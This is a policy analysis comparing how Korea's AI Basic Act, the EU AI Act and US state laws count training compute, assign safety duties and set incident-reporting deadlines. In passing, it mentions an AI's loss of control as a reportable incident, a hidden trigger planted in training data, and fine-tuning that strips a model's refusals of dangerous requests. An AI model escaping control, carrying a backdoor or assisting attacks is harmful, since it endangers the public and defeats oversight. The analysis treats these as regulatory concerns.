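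Counting experiments would also be awkward, because one set of experiments can guide several models. If it guided four, the developer could add either the whole 1 × 10^25 or a quarter of it to each model's total. The better reading is probably that experiments count only if their parameters or data go into the final model, but a strict official could cite the words "all training-related computation".

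Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and has 400 billion active parameters. Generating 10 trillion tokens with it takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training a student with 50 billion parameters on that text takes 3 × 10^24. The student's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the developer counts only generating the text and training the student, but 2.11 × 10^26 if the developer also counts the teacher's training.

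The lower figure fits the law better. The condition concerns the compute used to train the AI being assessed, and the teacher's developer used the 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a different one. Counting the teacher's training compute would also bring in thousands of small models trained on text from a commercial chatbot, and most of their developers could not find out how much compute was used to train the chatbot. However, the compute used to generate the text should count, because the text was generated to train the student.

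The drawback is that a student can acquire much of its teacher's ability for a small fraction of the compute. A company could train a very large model, keep it for internal use and sell only the student, whose total compute might be far below 10^26. One could argue that the teacher's training was "training-related" because the company trained the teacher solely to produce the student. This reading is strained, but less so when the same company made both models for that purpose.

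A developer makes a merged model by combining the parameters of two or more existing models, for example by averaging them. A cumulative total should include the compute used to train the original models, because that training clearly contributed to the merged model's performance. Merging itself takes hardly any computation, so if the total started at the merge, anyone could combine two large models into a new one with almost no counted training compute.

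A developer that merges models should count any shared training only once. Most merges combine versions of the same base model. If the base took 7 × 10^25 FLOP and two fine-tuned versions took another 1 × 10^25 each, the merged model's total is 9 × 10^25. Adding the two versions' totals would give 1.6 × 10^26, because it would count the base twice.

A product can also use several models without merging them, for example by sending easy questions to one model and hard questions to another. The total then depends on whether "the AI" means a model or a system, which is a product that may contain several models. BSA points out that neither the draft notice nor the act makes clear which of these the duty applies to. Two separately trained models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each could together reach the threshold if the duty applies to systems, but neither would reach it if the duty applies to models. BSA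 wants the ministry to choose models, and the compute test supports that choice, because developers train individual models and the same model can be part of hundreds of products.

Compute is easier to count for mixture-of-experts models, since only the active parameters add to the total. If a developer removes some of the experts (the specialised parts of the model) after training, it would be hard to justify deducting the compute used to train them, because the experts were trained together and the remaining ones would probably have turned out differently without the others.

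Number formats matter because the threshold is set in floating-point operations. Developers increasingly train models with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which makes each operation cheaper. An 8-bit floating-point multiplication is still one floating-point operation, and nothing in the wording BSA quotes suggests counting it as half. The same budget therefore buys more operations that count toward the threshold than it did a few years ago.

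Integer arithmetic, which uses only whole numbers, could be a loophole. Read literally, a threshold in floating-point operations excludes integer operations, so a model trained largely with integers could have a low total even if its training took a lot of computation. The draft notice suggests that integer operations do count, since it refers to all training-related "computation" (*yeonsan*), which covers both kinds of arithmetic. Counting an integer multiplication as equal to the floating-point one it replaces would be sensible, but the unit comes from the decree, which outranks the notice. For now, the loophole is small because developers use integers more for running finished models than for training them.

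### BSA's complaint

BSA's main objection to the counting rule is that the draft does not define "material contribution". It told the ministry that the exclusion could make an already unclear scope more complicated. It argued that fine-tuning, further training and adapting a model to a particular application are routine, and that businesses need to know which of these could trigger the safety duty. It asked the ministry to define the term in Article 3(2).

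BSA's criticism of the definition is fair, as the different totals in the worked example show, but its concern about routine fine-tuning seems overstated. Fine-tuning a model with 500 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.03% of the threshold. That could push a model over the threshold only if it was already at 9.997 × 10^25 FLOP. The exclusion matters far more to the few developers that use 10^25 FLOP or more on synthetic data, reinforcement learning or abandoned runs.

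The ministry could resolve most of these cases with a simple definition, such as counting a run only if its parameters, or data it produced, went into the finished AI. This would usually exclude failed runs and experiments, but it would include synthetic data, reinforcement learning and the ancestors of a merged model. The ministry would still have to decide how to treat rejected data and repeated calculations.

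BSA would prefer the ministry to go beyond a definition and move away from compute thresholds altogether. It asked for this in December 2025, partly because the government would have to keep updating the thresholds. A month later, the final decree kept the threshold. In August 2026, BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until a group of experts had finished reviewing the act. BSA said it expected the group to consider whether cumulative compute was still a suitable test.

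## How the EU and the US count the same operations

The European Union and three American states also base safety duties on the number of operations used to train a model, but their definitions can produce different totals for the same model. The EU has explained in detail which operations to include. This settles many of the questions that the Korean draft leaves open. The American definition is two sentences long and leaves more open than the Korean one.

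### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act has a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Their providers (the companies that put them on the market) must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

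In the EU, the compute figure is evidence of capability, and a provider can try to show that the evidence is misleading. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds 10^25. The standard for "most advanced" changes over time, much like Korea's state-of-the-art condition.

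Good safeguards do not help the provider's argument, because in the Commission's view a dangerous model with safeguards still poses a systemic risk that the provider has to manage. The duties apply while the Commission is deciding and end only when it tells the provider that it accepts the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The EU's duties could therefore apply to an unusually capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the Korean and American thresholds.

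The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

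The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation. The notification threshold seems unchanged, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still listed it as 10^25 in August. It now covers many more models than it once did. In April, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

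### What the EU includes and leaves out

Under the guidelines' general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Recital 111, in the act's explanatory introduction, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning isn't named there, but it clearly counts too, because the guidelines include any compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters.

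The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, although the recital refers to work done "prior to deployment", which could suggest that the count stops when a model goes on sale. The Commission expects the provider to monitor the total compute throughout, so a provider could not stay below the threshold by releasing a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and finishing its training afterwards.

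For synthetic data, a provider counts the compute used to generate all of the text, including text it discards. The guidelines give the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. The Korean draft does not settle whether compute spent on discarded text counts.

Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, since a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Read literally, this exception would let a developer exclude the compute it used to generate its own synthetic data by publishing that data, though few developers would want to give rivals such a valuable dataset just to lower their total.

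The guidelines also list other computation that a provider may leave out:

- evaluations and other tests that only diagnose the model;
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training the teacher model used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning;
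- recalculating intermediate results to save memory.

A failed pre-training run is not listed by name. If the developer deletes the resulting model and keeps only what it learned, the exclusion for research should cover the run. If the developer starts again from a copy saved during the failed run, the compute used to train that copy counts, because the guidelines include the compute used to train any existing parameters that go into a new model. The same rule applies to merged models.

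The exclusion for teachers covers the teacher's own training, but running the teacher to produce private training data still counts. In the earlier distillation example, the student's EU total would therefore be 1.1 × 10^25, just enough for the presumption to apply.

The model in the worked example for Korea would have an EU total of 1.05 × 10^26 if its synthetic data was private and the developer reused nothing from the failed run. The most natural reading of the Korean draft gives the same total, but a Korean developer has to interpret the phrase "materially contribute" to reach it.

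The counting rules matter mainly for models trained with about 10^25 FLOP, since a model trained with ten times as much compute will be above the threshold whatever its provider leaves out. The rules would help more with doubtful cases in Korea, where disputes are likely to concern models near 10^26 FLOP.

### Estimates and the 30% margin

A provider may use any estimation method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% and records its assumptions. The guidelines describe the two standard approaches, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's design. Every operation counts equally, whatever its floating-point precision.

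The 30% margin applies to the estimate, not to the threshold. If a provider reports an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the 10^25 threshold. A cautious provider would therefore start preparing to notify at an estimate of about 7.7 × 10^24, because a total 30% higher would reach the threshold.

A footnote in the guidelines appears to contain a technical error. Under it, a provider can ignore the attention computation, which the formula 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out, if the model's number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens it takes in at once. For a model that takes in 128,000 tokens, one twelfth is only about 10,700. Large language models have billions of parameters, so practically every model meets this condition.

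The guidelines cite a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for the formula. That paper compares the one-twelfth figure with the model's width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. The footnote seems to use the number of parameters instead, by mistake. In the earlier example of very long training passages, where attention added about 50%, a provider that relied on the footnote would not realise that its estimate fell outside the 30% margin.

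Providers should make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks for notifying the Commission start then. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) likewise proposed that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. They also wanted the rules to clarify how certain a developer must be that it will pass the threshold.

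### The EU's one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for the modified version as its provider. Under the Commission's test, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The limit is relative because fine-tuning on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Under a fixed limit, a company that made the same kind of change to two models could become responsible only for the larger one.

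A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed figure instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. For an original model above 10^25 FLOP, the fixed figure is always lower than a third of the true total, so companies that plan heavy modifications have a good reason to ask the original provider for the true figure.

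If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties. For other models, the modifier only has to document its changes. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to meet the test, and described it as mainly a rule for the future.

Under the one-third rule, a modified model can exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold without either the modifier or the original provider clearly being responsible for it. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, but the added compute is only 22% of the original, so the modifier does not meet the one-third test. The original provider's own model is still below 10^25. The Commission could argue that the modifier is responsible anyway, because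 the test is only indicative and responsibility ultimately depends on whether the model changed significantly.

### The American definition

The American figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and set a lower figure of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. State lawmakers kept the 10^26 figure and its unit after President Trump revoked the order.

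California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition, almost word for word, under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The version that the governor signed in December 2025 also required a training cost above $100 million and covered some models distilled from frontier models. The amendment removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm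 Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an Illinois law with the same figure and unit takes effect on the same day.

The American definition includes integer operations, which closes the possible loophole for models trained largely with whole numbers. It does not mention synthetic data. The word "include" suggests that the listed stages are only part of what counts, so a regulator could argue that generating training text counts toward training compute, and the developer could reply that generating text is not training. The definition does not mention failed runs either, although "the original training run", in the singular, most naturally means the run that produced the model. It also provides no estimation method or permitted error.

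The definition covers only foundation models, which learn from broad data and can do many different tasks. It would exclude a model that only forecasts the weather, however much compute its training took. The EU guidelines also give weather models as an example of models that are not general-purpose. The Korean compute condition is not limited to general-purpose models.

The American threshold is also rigid. A developer cannot get its frontier model exempted by arguing that it is mediocre or out of date, and the definition does not let officials add a capable model below 10^26 FLOP. The 2025 model from the earlier example, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would still be a frontier model in California in 2029, when the Korean duty would probably have lapsed.

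A developer's duties depend partly on its size. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

### The rules side by side

The Korean entries on what to count follow the August 2026 draft of the Safety Notice, and those on estimation follow the 2025 draft guideline.

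| | Korea | EU | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10^26 or more | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Unit | Floating-point operations | Floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations |
| Legal effect | Fixed condition, with two further conditions | Rebuttable presumption | Fixed condition |
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning counts by name; reinforcement learning almost certainly counts | Counts, including the provider's updates after release | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count by name |
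| Synthetic data | Probably counts; rejected text is unclear | Counts, including rejected text, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Failed runs | Probably excluded if nothing is reused | Excluded if only the lessons are reused | Not mentioned |
| Modification by others | Modifier is responsible if a "substantial modification" brings the AI under the duty; term undefined | Modifier is responsible above one third of the original's compute | No separate rule |
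| Estimation method | Theoretical, empirical or statistical, or hardware logs | Any method accurate to within 30% | None given |

### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company offers a general-purpose model in Korea, the EU and California. It used 7 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train the model and another 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

The model passes the EU threshold one seventh of the way through pre-training. Later training doesn't affect whether the presumption applies, and the company should have notified the Commission before pre-training began. The company could argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it would have to explain why, given that the model is at 11 times the threshold.

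Under the Korean and Californian rules, the total reaches 10^26 only when the company is three quarters of the way through the later training. But California's law may apply much sooner, because its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute. If the company planned all the later training from the start, it was a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training.

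In Korea, the company could try to avoid the duty by arguing that the model does not meet the technology or risk condition. It could also try to show that more than a quarter of the later training (1 × 10^25 FLOP) did not materially improve performance, which would bring the total below 10^26. Neither argument would help in California, where all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts whether or not it improved performance.

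The outcome in California could change if 1.5 × 10^25 operations of the later compute went into generating private synthetic data and only 2.5 × 10^25 into reinforcement learning. If generating data does not count as training, the US total would be 9.5 × 10^25 and the model would not be a frontier model. The EU presumption would still apply. The Korean total would stay at 1.1 × 10^26, provided that "preprocessing" covers generating data.

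If a company estimates 1.1 × 10^26 operations with a 30% margin of error, the true total is between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU threshold, but it includes the 10^26 threshold used by Korea and California, so the estimate can't settle whether the model has reached it. The company would need a considerably more precise estimate for those two laws than the EU requires.

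The results differ most when two companies share the work. Suppose the first company pre-trains the model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it for anyone to download, and a second company does the remaining 4 × 10^25. In the EU, both have duties, because the first company's model is above 10^25 on its own and the second company's modification used 57% of the original's compute, which is more than a third.

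In Korea, the first company has no safety duty because its model's training compute is below the 10^26 threshold. The second company brings the total above the threshold. Under the Ministry of Science and ICT's draft notice, the second company would take on the whole duty if its work is a substantial modification and the model meets the other two conditions.

In California, perhaps neither company has any duties. The finished model counts as a frontier model because the compute total includes both the original training run and the later training. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold, and neither company used that much by itself.

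A regulator could argue that the second company should count the first company's training as its own, since the definition includes the original run. That reading would cover this model, but any start-up that fine-tuned a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations on a few thousand examples would also become a frontier developer. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, avoided that result with a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California State Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 1047*, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That rule would not have applied here, because the first company's model was below 10^26 operations and so was not covered.

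## Who must comply in Korea, and what they must do

Article 32 places the safety duty on "AI business operators", which covers almost every company that sells AI or services built on it. The ministry's lower-level rules limit the duty to fewer companies. Under the Safety Guideline, the developer that trained the AI must comply. The August 2026 draft of the Safety Notice also requires compliance from a business whose "substantial modification" brings an AI under the rule that was previously outside it.

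### Developers and AI-using operators

The act defines two kinds of AI business operator. A developer develops and provides AI. An AI-using operator offers products or services built on AI obtained directly or indirectly from a developer. A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it is both.

Park points out that the act barely distinguishes between the two roles and that the ministry had to divide the duties later. The ministry assigned the Article 32 duty to the developer. That is sensible for a duty that covers the AI's whole lifecycle, because a company that only builds an app on someone else's model can't change how that model was trained.

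According to Eichen, a company that outsources development may still be the developer, and so still have the duty, if it has enough control over the design. "Developing" also includes changing an existing AI in ways that significantly affect its performance.

Business customers mostly have no duties under the act. In Park's example, company A develops a hiring tool, B resells it, and C uses it to choose staff. The ministry treats A as both a developer and an AI-using operator, B as an AI-using operator, and C as a "user" with no duties. If the tool ran on a model that met all three conditions of the safety duty, Article 32 would apply to whoever trained that model, which might be A or a laboratory that licensed it to A.

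The word "provides" may leave a larger gap. At a Seoul seminar covered in ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described a lender that builds its own AI to screen loan applicants. The lender could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and is therefore neither a developer nor an AI-using operator. Kang did not endorse that reading and wanted the government to rule it out.

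The same argument would work for Article 32. A company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, use it only for its own research, and say that it provides AI to nobody. The argument fits the definition, but it leads to a poor result for a safety law, because such a model could still help an employee do serious harm or cause an accident by itself.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The draft notice does not define "substantial modification". The Safety Guideline has five examples, which Eichen gives in English:

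- retraining at least a third of the AI's parameters;
- fine-tuning that changes what the AI covers or how risky it is;
- changing the AI's architecture;
- integrating the AI with a high-impact AI;
- changing where or how the AI is deployed so that its use expands.

In the first example, Eichen's text has "retaining" a third of the parameters, which is almost certainly a slip for "retraining". Read literally, it would make doing nothing a substantial modification, because a company that changed nothing would retain all the parameters.

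The one-third figure resembles the EU's rule for modifiers, but it applies to parameters, while the EU's applies to compute. Ordinary full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, however little data the company uses. The earlier example of a fine-tuning job, at about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, would cost roughly $42,000. If the model is not a mixture of experts, that job would retrain all of it and easily meet the Korean example, but it would use far less than the third of the original compute set by the EU's rule.

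Many companies fine-tune more cheaply by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. This would not meet the first example but could meet the second. Fine-tuning on a few thousand training examples can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, which raises its risk a good deal but hardly changes its size or cost.

The last three examples may involve no training, in which case they cannot lift an AI over the compute threshold, but they can affect whether it meets the other two conditions. The earlier weather model, for example, might pose no broad and serious risk as a forecasting aid. If a power company connected it to software that runs the national grid without human review, the model could meet the risk condition, and the power company might then have the duty.

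The guideline and the draft notice seem to differ on models that are already above the threshold and already covered. As Eichen describes the guideline, a company that substantially modifies such a model may become responsible. The draft notice, as BSA describes it, applies to a company that brings an AI within the rule, which a company cannot do with a model that is already covered. Under the guideline's approach, a small company that did the $42,000 job above could fall under Article 32 if it started from a covered model. The notice's narrower wording avoids that result but leaves unclear who must assess the modified version.

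The Korean wording helps slightly to clarify how big a change must be. BSA's Korean text labels the test *siljiljeok*, the same ambiguous word as in the counting rule, but describes the rule itself with *sangdanghage*, which means "considerably". If the notice uses *sangdanghage*, a small but real improvement would not be enough.

### When a second company crosses the line

The rule is hardest to apply when two companies share the training. For example, one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second licenses it and trains it with another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, all of which counts, so the total is 1.05 × 10^26. If the change is substantial and the finished model meets the technology and risk conditions, the second company has the whole safety duty, and the base developer has none because its own model never reached the threshold.

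BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), the English version of its August comments, objects that this puts the burden on the company that knows least. Article 32 requires risk management over the AI's entire life cycle, including the original training. Fine-tuning someone else's model does not let a company see the training data, design, test results or known weaknesses. BSA wants the company that modifies a model to answer only for risks from its own modification, and it does not want the base developer to become automatically responsible for what others later do to its model.

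Under this remedy, nobody would have to examine the rest. The base developer would still have no duty under Article 32, and the second company would answer only for what it added, so about 86% of the training compute would fall outside anyone's safety duty. Risks also can't always be divided this way. A model might learn chemistry during the original training and how to carry out long projects during the later training. The danger would come from the combination, and it would be hard to say which company caused it.

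This case also differs from the routine fine-tuning by a deployer that BSA describes. Training with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $21 million under the earlier assumptions. A company with that budget can afford to test the finished model, and can ask for the base developer's documents before signing a licence. Tests of the finished model reveal most dangerous abilities, whoever trained it. They don't reveal some problems, such as a hidden trigger planted in the original data, and BSA is right that the second company may be unable to check for these.

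There are reasons to have some rule of this kind. The EU's act reassigns roles after a substantial change, and Park criticises Korea's high-impact rules because neither the act nor the guidelines do so. The draft notice would reassign roles for the safety duty, and it would stop companies from avoiding Article 32 by dividing one large training job between them.

It would be better to leave the whole duty with the second company, let it rely on the base developer's records, and require the base developer to supply them. That requirement would probably need an amendment to the act, since Article 32 does not apply to AI below the compute standard. For now, the second company depends on its contract with the base developer to get the records. If it downloaded an open model, it may have only a standard licence and no right to any records.

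A smaller addition could take a model above the threshold without giving either company the duty. If the base model used 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the second company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, but the addition is only 2% of the original. If the ministry decided that 2% is not substantial, neither company would have the duty. If the base developer did the same extra training itself, it would be the developer of a covered AI regardless of the size of the addition.

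The issue extends beyond the safety duty. At the November seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service said that the act does not adequately address how developers and operators share responsibility. Jeong wanted lawmakers to consider, for example, a model that was sound when supplied but became defective through later training or updates.

### Whether the duty attaches to a model or a system

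The wording of Article 32 suggests that it covers AI systems, though BSA wants the ministry to confirm that it applies to AI models and not to the systems built from them. In Park's translation, the article requires a business to ensure the safety of "an AI system" above the compute standard. CSET's translation of the definitions describes an AI system as one that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, with varying autonomy and adaptability. A large language model arguably does that without any additional parts, so the definition can include models, but it isn't specific to them.

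Suppose 200 companies build products on one model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the duty applies to the model, its developer assesses it once and files one set of results. If the duty applies to systems, there are 200 of them, each with the same training total. The guideline would still place the duty on the company that trained the AI, so that company would have to assess products it did not design and may not know about. BSA's answer is more workable in this case.

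A model's danger depends partly on the system it is used in. The same model is riskier when it can run programs and send money than when it can only answer questions. Two of the guideline's examples of substantial modification, integration with a high-impact AI and wider deployment, make sense only if the ministry is concerned with the system as well as the model.

A notice cannot replace the word "system" in the act with "model", but the ministry could treat the model's developer as responsible and require it to test the model with the tools and in the uses that it supports. That would keep one responsible developer and one filing while still accounting for how people use the model. BSA expects a working group reviewing the act to take up the question.

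### Foreign companies

According to Cooley, the act applies to AI outside South Korea if it affects users or the market there. A Californian company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Seoul is therefore subject to Article 32, just as a Korean company would be. It is less clear what happens when a foreign developer publishes a model for free download and Koreans use it without dealing with the developer. Those uses could affect the Korean market, but the ministry would find it hard to make the developer comply.

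A foreign AI business with no address or office in Korea must also appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three size tests. The International Trade Administration converts the amounts into dollars:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
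- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

A business that meets none of these must still appoint a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order under the act.

Only the third test expressly refers to Korea. Neither the International Trade Administration nor Shin & Kim describes the revenue tests as limited to Korean sales. If sales outside Korea count, a company with $7 million of AI revenue worldwide and a few Korean customers would need a representative.

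The size tests do not depend on training compute. A new laboratory could spend $140 million of investors' money on a model, release it with almost no revenue, and be subject to the safety duty without needing a representative. The laboratory would then have to send its results to the ministry directly. But most companies that can afford such a training run will meet at least the second test.

The company must appoint the representative in writing and notify the ministry. The representative must have an address or place of business in Korea. It only submits the safety results, and couldn't do much of the work needed to produce them without the developer's engineers.

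### Identifying, assessing and reducing risk

The act covers the first part of the duty, risk management over the AI's life cycle, in a single line. Eichen describes the steps that the guideline sets out for managing that risk.

The developer first looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and ways to misuse the AI, drawing on research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make the AI do harm. It must document this work and update it every quarter.

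Next it assesses each risk by its severity, importance, likelihood and frequency, and by how well the company can manage it. The assessors must come from several disciplines and be independent of the teams that build, sell and market the AI. The separation matters because a product team with a launch date has an interest in finding that a risk is small. This independence is only internal, and Eichen describes no requirement for an outside auditor.

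The developer then ranks the risks by severity and likelihood and chooses a measure to reduce each one. The company's approval process must be more demanding for greater risks. Afterwards the developer repeats the assessment to see whether the measures worked.

For example, red-teamers might find that a model can discover unknown flaws in hospital software and write programs to exploit them. The assessors judge that an attack would be severe and fairly likely, because many people could use the model this way. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and lets only vetted security firms use the relevant abilities. If the red-teamers try again and can still get around these safeguards, the developer has to do more to reduce the risk, or a senior manager has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

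The guideline does not seem to set a level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model. A company could follow every step, conclude that a serious risk remains, approve it at the highest level and still release the model. The ministry would learn of this from the results if the company described the risk candidly.

### Monitoring for accidents

The second part of the duty is to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents. Under the guideline, a developer sets criteria for what counts as an incident and watches continuously for incidents and their early warning signs. A dedicated team with varied expertise responds to them. The team must be independent of the company's business interests and able to bring in outside experts. The developer also writes procedures for each stage, from noticing an incident to reviewing it afterwards, and trains everyone involved in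 the AI's life cycle to follow them.

The guideline's examples of incidents include harmful or illegal output, leaks of personal data, major malfunctions, loss of control, and physical or social harm from what the AI produces. The draft notice defines an incident more abstractly, as a case where a "malfunction of an AI or a similar cause" leads to a risk becoming reality or to serious harm to public safety.

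That wording fits misuse poorly. If a criminal asks a model for help with a cyberattack and gets it, the model may have worked as it usually does. Its failure to refuse could count as a malfunction, but that is harder to argue if the developer never trained it to refuse. The ministry could fix this by naming misuse in the definition, as the guideline already does for risk identification.

BSA, by contrast, worries that the definition covers too much. It counts any risk that becomes reality as an incident, so BSA fears that developers will have to report trivial errors such as wrong answers. A company could plausibly respond by identifying fewer risks, so that it has fewer incidents to report. BSA proposes a minimum level of harm, which would remove much of this incentive. But if the minimum required actual death or injury, developers would not have to report a loss of control that they stopped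 in time.

### Deadlines

In August 2026, none of the specific deadlines was binding, because the notice that is to set them was still a draft.

| What the developer must do | Deadline | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the first results | 3 months after determining that the AI is covered | Guideline; also in the 2025 draft notice |
| Submit further results | 1 month, if a modification increases risk or the developer finds new risks | Guideline |
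| Report that an incident has happened | 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Guideline and 2026 draft notice |
| Report on the initial response | 7 days after the first incident report | 2026 draft notice; guideline also has 7 days |
| Report on the outcome | 15 days after the first incident report | 2026 draft notice; guideline also has 15 days |

If a developer decided on the day the act took effect that its AI was covered, it would have had until about 22 April 2026 to submit its first results. Under the one-month rule, a company that updates a model every few weeks may have to file several times a year, because a more capable version will often bring some new risk.

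BSA's English text is slightly unclear about when the 15 days begin, but in its Korean text both later periods run from the first incident report. If a developer learns of an incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March and reports it at 9 a.m. on 2 March, its report on the initial response is due by 9 March and its final report by 17 March. The final report must cover the cause, the scale of the harm, what the developer has done about any remaining risk, and how it will prevent a repeat.

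BSA says 15 days is too short and wants the final report to be due as soon as practicable. Finding out why a large model behaved badly can take months, but without a fixed deadline a developer could easily put off the report indefinitely. The ministry could ask for whatever the developer knows after 15 days and let it complete the report later.

BSA also says that the 24-hour deadline is out of line with the EU and California. The EU rule it cites allows 15 days in general, 10 days for a possible death and two days for the most disruptive cases. But that rule covers high-risk AI systems, which resemble Korea's high-impact category more than AI above a compute threshold. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The comparison is also a little unfair because Korea's first report is only a notice that an incident has occurred, and two fuller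 reports follow. A short notice within a day seems reasonable for a severe accident and excessive for a minor one, so whether the deadline is reasonable depends largely on how the ministry defines an incident.

Under the draft, the reporting period starts when a business becomes "aware" of an incident, which could mean when it first suspects one or when it has confirmed one. BSA prefers confirmation, but a slow investigation would then delay the report. The draft also leaves unclear whether the developer or the company running the service must report. If a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company running it will probably know days before the model's developer does, so the developer would be wise to require prompt notice of incidents in its contracts.

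### Orders, fines and the grace period

A developer that breaches the safety duty in Article 32 does not face an immediate fine, because that breach is not among the three grounds for a fine that Chambers lists under Article 43(1). The grounds are failing to tell users in advance that a service uses AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, and failing to comply with a corrective order.

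The ministry would have to investigate and establish a breach before it could order the developer to correct it, for instance by carrying out the missing risk assessment or submitting the results. Only if the developer disobeyed could the ministry fine it, by up to 30 million won (about $20,000). A company can be fined sooner for failing to tell users they are talking to a chatbot than for failing to examine whether its model could help make a weapon.

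Ordering compliance before imposing a fine makes some sense, since the conditions for the safety duty are vague and a developer may honestly believe they don't apply. The size of the fine is harder to defend. On the cost assumptions used earlier, $20,000 pays for about six minutes of a 29-day training run at the Korean threshold. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is at least €15 million.

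Park and the International Trade Administration also mention suspension orders. Obeying one could cost a large developer far more than any fine, but the maximum fine for disobeying it appears to be the same 30 million won. The act therefore relies heavily on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government and avoid bad publicity. That may be enough for large companies with customers in Korea, but it is unlikely to sway a foreign developer with no business there.

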